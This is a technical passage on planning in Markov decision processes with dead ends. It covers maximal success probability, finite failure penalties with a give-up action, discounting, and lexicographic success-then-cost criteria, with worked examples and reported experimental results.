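In the crossing example without the detour, the graph search removes the bank, and a planner who still wants to cross needs to know how likely success can be made. P* satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation, with a maximum in place of the minimum and no cost term:

P(x) = max over actions a of Σ p(y | x, a) · P(y)

P is 1 at the goal. At the rock, the equation becomes P(d) = P(d), which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, which gives the careful crossing a 0.99 probability of success and the hasty one 0.10. If the value is wrongly set to 1, both crossings appear certain to succeed, and the planner again cannot tell them apart. The same problem arises with two rocks that lead only to each other, because the equation requires only that their values be equal. Both can be 1 although neither rock leads to the goal.

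False solutions arise because moving around inside a trap doesn't change the probability of success. In effect, the equation describes a problem in which every step is free and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so it has the same difficulty as the bus shelter with free waiting.

Setting P to 0 at the dead ends and 1 at the safe states removes some false solutions but not all. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, give an example that we can picture as two camps, A and B. The hiker can walk between them as often as they like. From B the hiker can also take a raft, which has an even chance of reaching the far bank or the rock. P* is 0.5 at both camps, so neither is a dead end or a safe state. With the rock fixed at 0, the equations are

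P(A) = P(B) and P(B) = max(P(A), 0.5)

and any shared value from 0.5 to 1 solves them. Haddad and Monmege note that a standard reference on model checking gets this point wrong.

### Starting from 0

P* is the smallest solution with values between 0 and 1. Value iteration converges to it if every state except the goal starts at 0. After k sweeps, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so the values never fall. Camp B's value rises to 0.5 on the first sweep, and camp A's does on the second. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes value iteration as the method of choice in most modern tools because it handles large problems well.

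Starting from 0 doesn't give a program a rule for when to stop. Haddad and Monmege show this with a process that we can picture as two ten-step corridors that meet at a junction. One corridor ends at the goal and the other at a dead end. From the junction, a walker enters either corridor with equal probability. After each later step, the walker is equally likely to be one place further along or back at the junction. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5.

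They ran PRISM on this problem with a threshold of 0.001. When the program tested the absolute change between sweeps, it stopped after 10 sweeps and reported a probability of about 0.00098. When it tested the relative change, it stopped after 780 sweeps and reported 0.198. Both times it reported that value iteration had converged and gave no warning.

As with the free loops in the previous section, even the correct values don't determine a good policy. Walking back and forth between the camps for ever attains the maximum but never reaches the far bank. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, likewise build the policy backwards from the goal, using only actions that attain the maximum. The resulting policy is to walk from A to B, then take the raft.

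### Collapsing traps

Interval iteration can stop only if its runs from below and above meet. At the camps, the run from above starts at 1 and stays there. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) states that the limit from above can differ from the true value exactly when the problem contains traps, which are called end components in verification.

Haddad and Monmege therefore remove the traps first. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which no action can lead outside and every state can reach every other. A program finds the largest end components by deleting every action that may leave the current set and splitting what remains into groups of mutually reachable states. It repeats this on each group until nothing changes, which takes polynomial time.

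The program then merges each trap that has an exit into one state and keeps only the actions that may leave it. It merges all traps without an exit into one failure state with value 0. Merging is valid because the process can get from any state in an end component to any other with probability 1, so they all have the same P*. The two camps become one state with one action, the raft. Its equation, P = 0.5, has a single solution.

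After the merge, the value iteration runs that start from 0 and from 1 converge to the same values. On the corridor problem, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 sweeps and returned a range from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

They also bound the number of sweeps in advance. Once the traps are gone, every policy has a probability of at least η^I of reaching the goal or the failure state within a fixed number of steps, I, where η is the smallest transition probability. So the gap between the two runs after k · I sweeps is at most (1 − η^I)^k. For the corridors, I is 10 and η is 0.5, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 after about 70,700 sweeps, nearly seven times as many as the program needed.

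*Sound Value Iteration* speeds up this process by tracking the probability p that a run has reached the goal within k steps and the probability q that its outcome is still undecided. Consider a state where each try succeeds with probability 0.001, fails for good with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. After one step, p is 0.001 and q is 0.998. An undecided run is back where it started, so the probability P of ever reaching the goal satisfies P = p + q · P, which gives P = p/(1 − q) = 0.5. Interval iteration would need about 3,450 sweeps to narrow the range to 0.001. With several undecided states, the program calculates bounds from the lowest and highest possible values among them.

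*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), a later version of the games paper, has a similar example in which interval iteration takes 682 iterations to reach a precision of 10^-6 and the faster method takes one. Choices make the calculation harder because the policy that is best over k steps may not be best overall.

Some recent methods correct the upper values without merging states. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) covers games where players choose their moves simultaneously and may need to randomise. Its method repeatedly lowers the value of each problematic trap to the best value a player can obtain by leaving it. This produced the first reliable stopping test for value iteration on such games.

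*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead discounts the upper run, after finding the states where success is certain or impossible. The method is for problems where the probabilities are known only as ranges, but the camps show how it works. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value of walking back and forth starts at 1, shrinks by 0.1% per sweep and falls below the lower run's 0.5 after 693 sweeps, so the program can then stop. The discount also lowers the value of real success, so the factor has to be close enough to 1 for the required precision. How close depends on how many steps successful runs take.

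None of these methods removes value iteration's exponential worst case, whereas linear programming takes polynomial time. However, *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on common verification benchmarks.

### Searching without listing every state

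Finding all the traps in advance requires the whole graph, which may not fit in memory. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues developed a heuristic search called FRET, short for "Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps", that looks for traps only where they affect the current answer. It starts with values that are nowhere below P*, for instance 1 everywhere, and alternates between two steps:

1. Back up the states that the best-looking policies can visit from the start, until their values satisfy the equation.
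2. In the graph of all actions that attain the maximum, find each group of mutually reachable states that contains no goal and has no way out. If no other action leaves the group either, set its values to 0. Otherwise, set them to the value of the best action that may leave it.

At the camps, when every value starts at 1, the raft appears certain to succeed. These values already satisfy the equation, so FRET goes straight to the second step. It finds that the rock has no exit and sets the rock's value to 0.

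The raft's value then drops to 0.5, but both camps stay at 1 because the hiker can walk between them. FRET now identifies the camps as a trap whose best exit is worth 0.5, and lowers both to that value. The next search finds nothing to correct. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues show that the values converge to P* because each step can only lower them and never takes them below P*.

They tested FRET on 15 problems from a planning competition in which blocks can explode and destroy what lies beneath them. With 2 GB of memory, FRET solved six problems and value iteration solved four. FRET also solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth. But only FRET used SixthSense, a program that learns rules for recognising dead ends. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) pointed out in *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* that it is therefore unclear whether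 FRET's advantage came from its search or from recognising dead ends.

FRET is least efficient when there are no dead ends. As Kolobov and colleagues explained in 2012, P* is then 1 everywhere, so the starting values are already correct. To confirm this, FRET still has to build the graph of all the states that any policy can reach, because every action attains the maximum.

Steinmetz and colleagues proposed a variant, FRET-π, which looks for traps only among the actions that the current policy has selected and ignores other actions that tie with them. Each check covers a much smaller graph, although the program may need more rounds. FRET-π has the same convergence guarantee.

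### The 2016 experiments

Steinmetz and colleagues compared these methods on 1,089 tasks, allowing each run up to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The tasks came from planning competitions, from deliveries and similar jobs with limited resources, and from simulated attacks on computer networks. They ran each method with and without a dead-end test to separate the effect of search from the effect of recognising dead ends.

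The test assumes that the planner can choose the outcome of every action, then applies a quick estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate shows that the goal is unreachable even under this assumption, the state is a dead end. Because the estimate simplifies the problem further, the test can miss some dead ends, but it never labels a state a dead end when the goal can be reached from it.

In 164 of the tasks, a run could return to an earlier state, so traps were possible. The table shows how many of these tasks each method solved exactly when it used an estimate called h^max to test for dead ends.

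| Method | Without dead-end test | With dead-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 81 | 83 |
| FRET | 81 | 84 |
| FRET-π | 96 | 105 |

The original FRET was hardly better than value iteration when both had the same test, so its earlier lead probably came largely from SixthSense. FRET-π was clearly better than both. On the exploding blocks, it solved 14 of 15 tasks with the test, compared with six for each of the others. It sometimes visited a thousandth as many states as value iteration. But it did slightly worse on NoMystery, a set of delivery tasks. There it visited about a fifth as many states but took about 20 times as long, because it needed so many rounds.

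In the other 925 tasks, no run could return to an earlier state, often because each action used part of a fixed budget. Such tasks have no traps to eliminate, so ordinary heuristic search is enough. Without a dead-end test, value iteration solved 546 tasks and the heuristic search program LRTDP solved 581. With the best test, they solved 658 and 718. Recognising dead ends therefore helped more on these tasks than switching to heuristic search, whereas switching to FRET-π helped more on the tasks with possible traps.

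A planner that only needs to determine whether P* exceeds some threshold can often stop sooner by keeping both a lower and an upper bound on P*. The search can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of a company asking whether an attacker could reach its customer database with a probability above 0.01. In the simulated attacks, where success was usually unlikely, the upper bound quickly fell below 0.2 but took much longer to fall below 0.1.

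## What does a finite price on failure achieve, and how high must it be?

P* measures how likely success can be, but not whether a safer route is worth its extra cost. A planner can make that comparison by assigning failure a finite cost, which Kolobov and colleagues call the penalty, D. In the simplest form, a run that enters a dead end incurs D and stops.

In the crossing example, the rock then costs D instead of infinity. The careful crossing has an expected cost of 10 + 0.01D and the hasty crossing 1 + 0.9D. With D = 100, these are 11 and 91, so the two crossings no longer tie. Value iteration from 0 made the same comparison at each sweep, but with the number of sweeps, k, in place of D, so the rock's value kept rising. The penalty stops that value from rising above D.

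### When a risky state costs more than a dead end

Kolobov and colleagues point out two problems with this simple version. The dead ends, where D must be charged, may not be known in advance. A graph search can find them, but only if there are few enough states to list.

The other problem is that a state with some chance of success can cost more than a dead end. With D = 5, the hasty crossing costs 5.5 and the careful one 10.05, so the bank costs 5.5 while the rock costs 5. At the fork upstream, where one branch leads to the bank and the other to the rock, the planner would send the hiker to the rock.

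At the bank, any D above 10 corrects this. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state where no D does. Its only action costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

which is always ε more than the cost of a dead end. The example depends on an action whose cost rises with D. If the action had a fixed cost c, the state would cost less than a dead end once D exceeded c/ε. For a rare success, though, c/ε can be far above any penalty that the planner had in mind.

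### The give-up action

Kolobov and colleagues solve both problems by letting the planner give up in any state, not only in dead ends. Giving up costs D and ends the run, so no state can cost more than D. The Bellman equation becomes

J(x) = min { D, min over actions a of [ c(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) · J(y) ] }

A problem that uses this rule is called an fSSPUDE, short for a finite-penalty stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends. D is now the highest expected cost the planner will accept to reach the goal. The traveller with a concert ticket loses only the price of the ticket by missing the concert, so a journey that costs more than that is not worth making.

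An fSSPUDE is an ordinary SSP in which every state has one more action, which costs D and always leads to the goal. Giving up at once in every state is a proper policy, so the first classical condition holds. The second holds because the definition of an fSSPUDE requires infinite cost for any policy that might never reach the goal or give up. Value iteration therefore converges from any real starting values to the only real-valued solution. But a policy that is proper in the new problem may never get the hiker across, because giving up now counts as reaching the goal.

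The limit of D must apply at every state that a run visits. Kolobov and colleagues apply it this way in their equation and algorithms, but their written definition takes the smaller of D and a policy's total expected cost from the starting state. Under that definition, both crossings would get the value D, because both have infinite expected cost, and they would tie again.

The table shows the three choices at the bank.

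| D | Give up | Hasty: 1 + 0.9D | Careful: 10 + 0.01D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.05 | give up |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.10 | give up and hasty |
| 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.045 | 10.1005 | hasty |
| 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.18 | 10.102 | careful |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 11 | careful |

The planner gives up if D is below 10, chooses the hasty crossing if D is between 10 and about 10.11, and chooses the careful crossing if D is higher. The hasty crossing costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding D, so it beats giving up only if D is more than 10. The careful crossing costs 9 more than the hasty one and cuts the failure probability by 0.89, so it is better once D exceeds 9/0.89.

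With D = 5, the bank and the rock both cost 5, so the planner no longer prefers the rock at the fork and may choose either branch. A safe state can also have a cost of D. Getting 20 heads in a row takes 2,097,150 tosses on average, so with a cost of 1 per toss and D = 1,000,000, the planner gives up before the first toss, although success is certain if it keeps tossing. When a state's computed cost is D, the goal may therefore be impossible to reach from there, or reachable only at an expected cost of D or more.

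The penalty D is also a good starting value for value iteration. Giving up everywhere is a proper policy that costs D from every state except the goal, so setting those states to D starts the iteration from that policy's cost. In the crossing example, one sweep then gives the right values. If the values start at 0 instead, the rock's value rises by 1 per sweep and takes D sweeps to reach D.

If staying on the rock cost nothing, a stranded hiker would never choose to give up at cost D, so the give-up action would not change J*. The second classical condition would fail, as it did for the bus shelter with free waiting. Starting value iteration at D would still give the best cost over proper policies, which is D at the rock.

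Giving up can also represent a real action, such as calling a rescue helicopter at a fixed price. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats giving up as a reset, available in every state at a fixed cost.

### How high must the penalty be?

If a policy also specifies where to give up, its expected cost is A + f · D, where f is the probability that the run ends with the penalty D and A is the expected cost of everything else. Plotted against D, this is a straight line with slope f. As D grows, the lines with the smallest slope, 1 − P*, are eventually the lowest. A finite problem has finitely many such policies, so above some finite penalty every optimal policy reaches the goal with probability P*. Kolobov and colleagues prove that this threshold exists, but they know of no principled way to choose a D above it.

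The lines for two policies cross where D equals the extra cost of the safer policy divided by the reduction in failure probability. The detour costs 20, which is 10 more than the careful crossing, and lowers the failure probability from 0.01 to 0. Even if the hiker can take this risk-free detour, the planner chooses the careful crossing up to D = 10/0.01 = 1,000.

The threshold can be high even when the failure probabilities are not small. Suppose a factory can choose between a production plan with an expected cost of 90 + 0.1D and a safer plan with an expected cost of 475 + 0.05D. Both plans cost 860 at D = 7,700, and the safer plan is cheaper only when D is higher than that. With D = 500, the first plan costs 140 and the safer one costs 500, the same as giving up.

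At the threshold itself, policies with very different chances of success can tie. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal or a dead end with equal probability. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the first action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 3, the same as the second's. A program may return either, so the hiker's chance of success is 0.5 or 1 depending on how it breaks ties. Success probability affects the result only through expected cost. Otsubo likewise criticises the method because it is unclear how the penalty relates to the resulting failure probability.

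*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit formula for a sufficient penalty. It multiplies the range of one-step rewards by the longest expected run under any proper policy, then divides by the smallest gap in success probability between two policies, where each pair's gap is measured at the state where it is widest. The product is the most a riskier policy can save, and the smallest gap is the least it adds to the probability of failure, so a penalty above the formula's value outweighs any saving.

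In the crossing example, one-step costs range from 0 to 10, a run ends after one step, and the gap is 0.89. The formula gives 10/0.89, or about 11.2, slightly above the true threshold of 10.11. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. This cannot be true in general, because the planner needs no penalty when the safest policy also has the lowest cost.

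The formula is hard to use. If two bridges fail equally often and one costs 10 and the other 10,000, the smallest gap is 0 and the formula gives no finite penalty. A planner would have to use the smallest gap above 0 instead. Finding the gap and the longest run also requires information about every proper policy, and with 30 states and two actions in each, there are more than a billion policies.

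The calculation is easier if actions have certain outcomes and some action always keeps the process safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers such problems with a discount factor γ, where every unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The process then stays there and incurs a charge K at every step. A policy that stays safe earns at least r_min per step for ever, while an unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps before the charges begin. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is better if

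K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 1.73 if H is 100. This formula contains no gap in probability because an unsafe action is certain to end in failure.

Another approach rewards success instead of penalizing failure. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula for a goal reward high enough to guarantee a requested success probability.

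### Experiments with different penalties

Kolobov and colleagues argue that a suitable D is usually easy to guess by looking at the problem. They tested this on 21 planning-competition problems, six with exploding blocks and 15 from a driving domain, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. With D = 500, the planner's policy for every problem was also optimal under an infinite penalty for failure. The planner was at least ten times as fast as a method that handled the infinite penalty directly.

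When Kolobov and colleagues raised the penalty D to 500 million, the running time grew by a factor of at most 1.5. Their program used estimates that identified most dead ends and set their values to D immediately. When they turned these estimates off and started every value at 0, the running time grew by orders of magnitude, because the program had to raise each dead end's value through repeated backups.

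Guessing the penalty worked on the 21 problems, but a planner who solves only the finite-penalty version cannot tell whether the guess was high enough.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, show how strongly the choice of penalty can affect the result. In one of their problems, a car crosses a triangular road network with 1,302 states. Its tyre may go flat after each move, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. The shortest route has few spares, while a longer route along the border has plenty. The planner had to minimise expected cost, including the penalty, while meeting a minimum probability of success.

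With D = 100, the car always reached the goal, whatever the requested minimum success probability. With D = 50, it succeeded about 94 per cent of the time even when the minimum was only 15 per cent. The success probability followed the requested minimum only at the two lowest penalties, 5 and 20.

A very high D can also cause problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid world from 0 to 5. Low penalties led to unsafe policies, and high ones slowed learning. A very high D can also make different costs round to the same number. Suppose two bridges each fail once in 100 crossings and cost 10 and 11, and D is 10 billion. The expected costs are 100,000,010 and 100,000,011, but single-precision arithmetic rounds both to 100,000,008, so comparing them no longer shows which bridge has the lower expected cost.

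### Discounting as a hidden penalty

Discounting also makes the cost of a dead end finite, because it works like a small chance of jumping to the goal after every action. A dead end that costs 1 per step has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ), so choosing γ also sets the penalty.

| γ | Cost of the rock: 1/(1 − γ) | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10.01 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.19 | 18.1 |
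| 0.99 | 100 | 10.99 | 90.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.99 | 900.1 |

The hiker reaches the rock one step after leaving the bank, so the rock's cost counts as γ/(1 − γ) in the last two columns. The careful crossing becomes the lower-cost one at a γ of about 0.91. If a detour with a cost of 20 is also available, the planner chooses it only once γ is slightly above 0.999.

A fixed penalty adds the same amount no matter when a run fails, but discounting adds less for later failures. With γ = 0.99, the rock adds 100 to the discounted cost if the hiker starts there, but only about 13 if it is 200 steps away. Discounting therefore favours policies that fail late.

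Discounting also penalizes dead ends differently if their costs per step differ. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested the effect by comparing discounted planners with his own algorithm, which puts success probability first and the cost of successful runs second. In two competition domains without a proper policy, the discounted planners found equally good policies once γ was above 0.3 for an exploding-blocks problem and above 0.95 for a problem with flat tyres. In both domains, every state that could not reach the goal had the same discounted cost, so discounting worked like a single penalty. But Teichteil-Königsbuch notes that there is no way to know the necessary γ in advance.

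He then designed a grid in which dead ends have different costs. Every move costs 1, and each door has a 0.25 probability of closing for good. A closed door adds 1 to the cost of every later move on one route and 3 on the other, which is safer and more direct. An agent trapped forever therefore incurs a cost of 2 per step on the first route and 4 on the second. The discounted planners did not find the highest success probability even with γ above 0.99. Increasing γ further raises the cost of both kinds of trap but keeps their ratio the same, which still counts in favour of the route where being trapped costs less.

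In a second version, the doors stay open, but each time the agent goes through one, the goal vanishes with probability 0.25. Both routes then have the same chance of success. The discounted planners achieved this chance, but their successful runs cost much more than necessary because they chose the route that would be cheaper if the goal vanished. With a give-up action and a suitable D, an agent that could no longer reach the goal would pay D and stop on either route, so the costs of continuing would not affect the choice of route.

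### When early failures are cheap

Even with a single penalty for all dead ends, a policy can score well because its failures happen early. Roche and colleagues give an example in which every step costs 5. A safe route takes four steps and always reaches the goal, for a total of 20. A risky route leads to a dead end on the first step with probability 0.6. Otherwise it takes four more steps to reach the goal, for a total of 25. A run that enters a dead end pays D = 10 and stops, so the expected cost of the risky route is

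0.4 · 25 + 0.6 · (5 + 10) = 19

The planner chooses the risky route because 19 is less than 20, although this route fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. Roche and colleagues call this a failure-seeking bias.

One reply is that D = 10 is too low, because failing costs less than the safe route. The risky route's expected cost is 13 + 0.6D, which exceeds 20 once D is above about 11.67.

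A stronger reply is that this example allows giving up only in dead ends. In an fSSPUDE, the planner can give up anywhere and would never choose the risky route. If D is below 20, giving up at the start has the lowest cost. If D is 20 or more, the safe route costs at most D, while the risky route costs at least 25. The same reasoning applies whenever some policy is certain to succeed. Another policy that costs more than the certain one when it succeeds cannot have the lowest overall cost, because each of its failures costs at least D.

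The give-up action does not offer this protection when every policy can fail. Suppose a hiker can climb a ridge at a cost of 10, with an even chance of reaching the goal or a dead end. The hiker can instead enter a gully at a cost of 1. The gully leads with probability 0.49 to a path that always reaches the goal for another 10, and otherwise to a dead end. The ridge is safer, and a successful run costs less there (10 rather than 11). Yet the expected cost is 10 + 0.5D for the ridge and 5.9 + 0.51D for the gully, so the planner chooses the gully for any D between about 12 and 410.

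If the gully's chance of success were also 0.5, its expected cost would be 6 + 0.5D. This is 4 less than the ridge's for every D, so no penalty would make the planner choose the ridge. This contradicts part of Kolobov and colleagues' theorem that, above the threshold, the optimal policies are exactly those that maximise success probability and then minimise the cost of successful runs. The part about success probability holds, and their proof sketch covers only that part.

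Whether the gully is the wrong choice depends on whether the costs of failed runs matter. Roche and colleagues argue that often they do not. A firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds has done nothing to put out the fire, so crashing sooner would have been no better. They therefore minimise the cost of successful runs alone, subject to a minimum success probability. But if the costs are in money, a failed attempt costs 10 on the ridge and only 1 in the gully, so someone who has to pay for failed attempts has a good reason to prefer the gully.

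## What happens if success comes first and cost second?

A planner that cannot assign a finite cost to failure can rank policies in two steps. It keeps only the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. Two papers from 2012 proposed this rule. Kolobov and colleagues call a problem with this objective an iSSPUDE, short for an infinite-penalty stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends. Teichteil-Königsbuch calls it a stochastic safest and shortest path problem, or S3P.

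At the river bank, the rule chooses the careful crossing without comparing costs, because that crossing succeeds with probability 0.99 and the hasty one with probability 0.10. The careful crossing's conditional cost is 10. Its success probability and conditional cost are both finite, however long a stranded hiker sits on the rock. The rule is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

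### A valley with three ways across

Cost matters only when policies are equally likely to succeed. For example, a hiker in state s wants to cross a valley and has three options. Every failed attempt ends in a dead end.

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | trail | 1 | bridge or ford, with probability 0.5 each |
| s | boat | 8 | goal with probability 0.6 |
| s | swim | 1 | goal with probability 0.5 |
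| bridge | cross | 10 | goal with probability 0.9 |
| ford | wade | 2 | goal with probability 0.3 |

P* is 0.9 at the bridge and 0.3 at the ford, so the trail succeeds with probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.6. The boat also succeeds with probability 0.6. Swimming succeeds with probability 0.5, which rules it out, although it costs only 1.

If 100 hikers take the trail, 50 come to the bridge, and 45 of them get across at a total cost of 11 each. The other 50 come to the ford, and 15 of them get across at a total cost of 3 each. The average cost for the 60 successful hikers is (45 · 11 + 15 · 3)/60 = 9. The boat's conditional cost is 8, so the hiker should take the boat.

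Half of the hikers on the trail reached the bridge, but three quarters of the successful ones did. Averaging over successful runs therefore requires different probabilities from averaging over all runs.

### Reweighting the probabilities

Suppose that the planner takes an action a in state x that attains P*(x), and continues with a policy that attains P* everywhere. The definition of conditional probability gives the chance that the next state was y, given that the run succeeded:

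P(next state is y | success) = P(next state is y, and success) / P(success) = p(y | x, a) · P*(y) / P*(x)

On the trail, this is 0.5 · 0.9/0.6 = 0.75 for the bridge and 0.5 · 0.3/0.6 = 0.25 for the ford. The new probabilities add up to 1 because a attains P*(x), meaning that the sum of p(y | x, a) · P*(y) equals P*(x). For swimming they would add up to only 0.5/0.6.

A dead end has P* equal to 0, so its new probability is 0 too. Kolobov and colleagues delete the dead ends and every action that doesn't attain P*, and keep the original costs. If C(x) is the lowest conditional cost from x, it satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with the new probabilities:

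C(x) = min over actions a that attain P*(x) of [ c(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) · P*(y)/P*(x) · C(y) ]

For the trail, the sum is 1 + 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 2 = 9, which matches the count of hikers.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, give a full proof that this works, for the case where every step costs 1. Take any path from the start s through x1, x2 and so on to the goal g. Its new probability is its old one multiplied by

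P*(x1)/P*(s) · P*(x2)/P*(x1) · … · P*(g)/P*(last state before g)

Everything cancels except P*(g)/P*(s), and P*(g) is 1. Reweighting therefore divides the probability of every successful path by the same number, P*(s).

A policy that succeeds with probability q in the original problem therefore succeeds with probability q/P*(s) in the reweighted one. This ratio is 1 exactly when q = P*(s), so the policies that are certain to succeed in the reweighted problem are those with the highest success probability in the original. For these policies, the reweighted probability of each successful path equals its original probability given success, so the expected cost in the reweighted problem equals the original expected cost given success. This argument works for any step costs.

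The reweighted problem has no dead ends, because every remaining state has P* above 0. A policy that attains P* from such a state now reaches the goal with probability 1, so a proper policy exists, which the classical theorem requires.

The theorem also needs every improper policy to have infinite cost from some state. Positive step costs ensure this. More generally, if staying in a trap had infinite cost before the reweighting, it still does, because reweighting doesn't change the probabilities inside the trap. In the trap's states with the highest P*, an action can attain P* only if it always leads to a state with the same P*. A run that stays in the trap therefore ends up among states with equal P*, where the ratio P*(y)/P*(x) is 1.

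### The algorithm

Kolobov and colleagues call their method Infinite-penalty Value Iteration. It has this order:

1. Compute P* for every state, with one of the methods described earlier.
2. Delete the dead ends and the actions that don't attain P*.
3. Replace each remaining probability p(y | x, a) with p(y | x, a) · P*(y)/P*(x).
4. Run value iteration on the new problem, from any real starting values.
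5. In each state, take the action that attains the minimum in the last equation.

The order matters because the new probabilities depend on P*. Both stages take polynomial time if the program uses a polynomial-time method such as linear programming. For problems with too many states to list, Kolobov and colleagues replace both stages with heuristic search from optimistic values.

Deleting actions in step 2 can still leave bad policies, such as the hiker walking between the two camps forever. Step 4 removes this policy because it has infinite cost in the reweighted problem, while taking the raft has finite cost.

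Step 2 also tests whether probabilities are exactly equal, and rounding errors can make this test fail. If rounding made the boat's success probability slightly lower than the trail's, the program would delete the boat and return a policy whose conditional cost is 9 instead of 8. A tolerance prevents this, but it also keeps actions that are slightly less safe, and many small losses of safety can add up over a long run.

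### What the second step saves

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues measured how much a planner loses by stopping after the first step. On Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses ice with holes in it and sometimes slides sideways, they compared their two-step method with policies that Storm, a verification program, computed only to maximise the probability of success.

On one grid, both policies had the same chance of success, but successful runs took 345 steps on average with Storm's policy and 34 with the two-step policy. Storm's policy makes the robot wander around an area without holes until it happens to slip out. The shortest path has ten steps, but it includes a move to the right beside a hole. To avoid any risk of falling into the hole, the two-step policy has the robot go up and come back repeatedly until it slides right by accident.

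They then generated 100 random grids of ten by ten squares. The table shows five of them.

| Highest success probability | Steps, two-step policy | Steps, Storm's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.52 | 300 | 629 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 138 |
| 0.91 | 11 | 5,880 |
| 0.91 | 13 | 149,358 |

Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps on about 90 of the 100 grids, and at least a thousand times as many on 23. Ties in success probability are common in this game because many moves carry no risk, and a program that only maximises P* breaks those ties without regard to which moves make progress.

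Teichteil-Königsbuch tested his algorithm, Goal-Probability and -Cost Iteration (GPCI), on planning-competition problems and on the grids with doors described earlier. Where a proper policy existed, GPCI found policies as good as those from ordinary value iteration. It was also the fastest method on the grids. He attributes this to GPCI not spending time on the costs of failed runs. Kolobov and colleagues found their two-stage search much slower than their search with a finite penalty, but they used different problems and programs from Teichteil-Königsbuch's.

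### When iSSPUDE and S3P coincide

The iSSPUDE and S3P definitions rank policies the same way but cover different problems. An iSSPUDE requires a policy to have infinite expected cost from any state where it may miss the goal. An S3P has no such condition, so it also covers zero-cost dead ends and negative costs. When every step outside the goal has a positive cost, both definitions apply and the optimal policies are the same.

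The broader definition handles Teichteil-Königsbuch's free dead end, where ordinary expected cost selected a policy that succeeds once in 20 runs. The safer policy reaches the goal at cost 1 with probability 0.9 and at cost 2 with probability 0.05. It therefore succeeds with probability 0.95, and its conditional cost, the expected cost given success, is (0.9 · 1 + 0.05 · 2)/0.95, or about 1.05. Another action has the same chance of success but costs 2 at the first step, so its conditional cost is about 2.05. The S3P rule therefore selects the safer policy with the lower-cost first step.

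Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the success probability and conditional cost of any stationary policy are finite, whatever the costs. There are finitely many such policies, so a best one always exists. GPCI is guaranteed to find it only if every step outside the goal has a positive cost. If the hiker could wait at s without cost, waiting would attain P*(s) at each step, and sweeps from 0 would give s a conditional cost of 0, as in the bus shelter with free waiting. The same remedy works for nonnegative costs, because the reweighted problem has a proper policy and its sweeps can start from that policy's cost.

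### Counting the cost of failed runs

Conditional cost excludes the cost of failed runs. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposes a criterion with a different second step, Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP). Like S3P, MCMP first keeps only the policies with the highest success probability. Among these it selects the one with the lowest expected cost over all runs, counting the cost of a failed run until it enters a dead end.

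In the valley, this reverses the choice. With the original probabilities, the trail's expected cost over all runs is 1 + 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2 = 7, and the boat's is 8. The table also shows two policies that both succeed with probability 1/3.

| Policy | Success probability | Average cost, successful runs | Average cost, failed runs | Average cost, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 0.6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
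| Boat | 0.6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Policy A | 1/3 | 16/3 | 7/3 | 10/3 |
| Policy B | 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The boat and policy B are better under conditional cost, while the trail and policy A are better under MCMP because their failed runs have low costs. For policy A, the average cost is 1/3 · 16/3 + 2/3 · 7/3 = 10/3.

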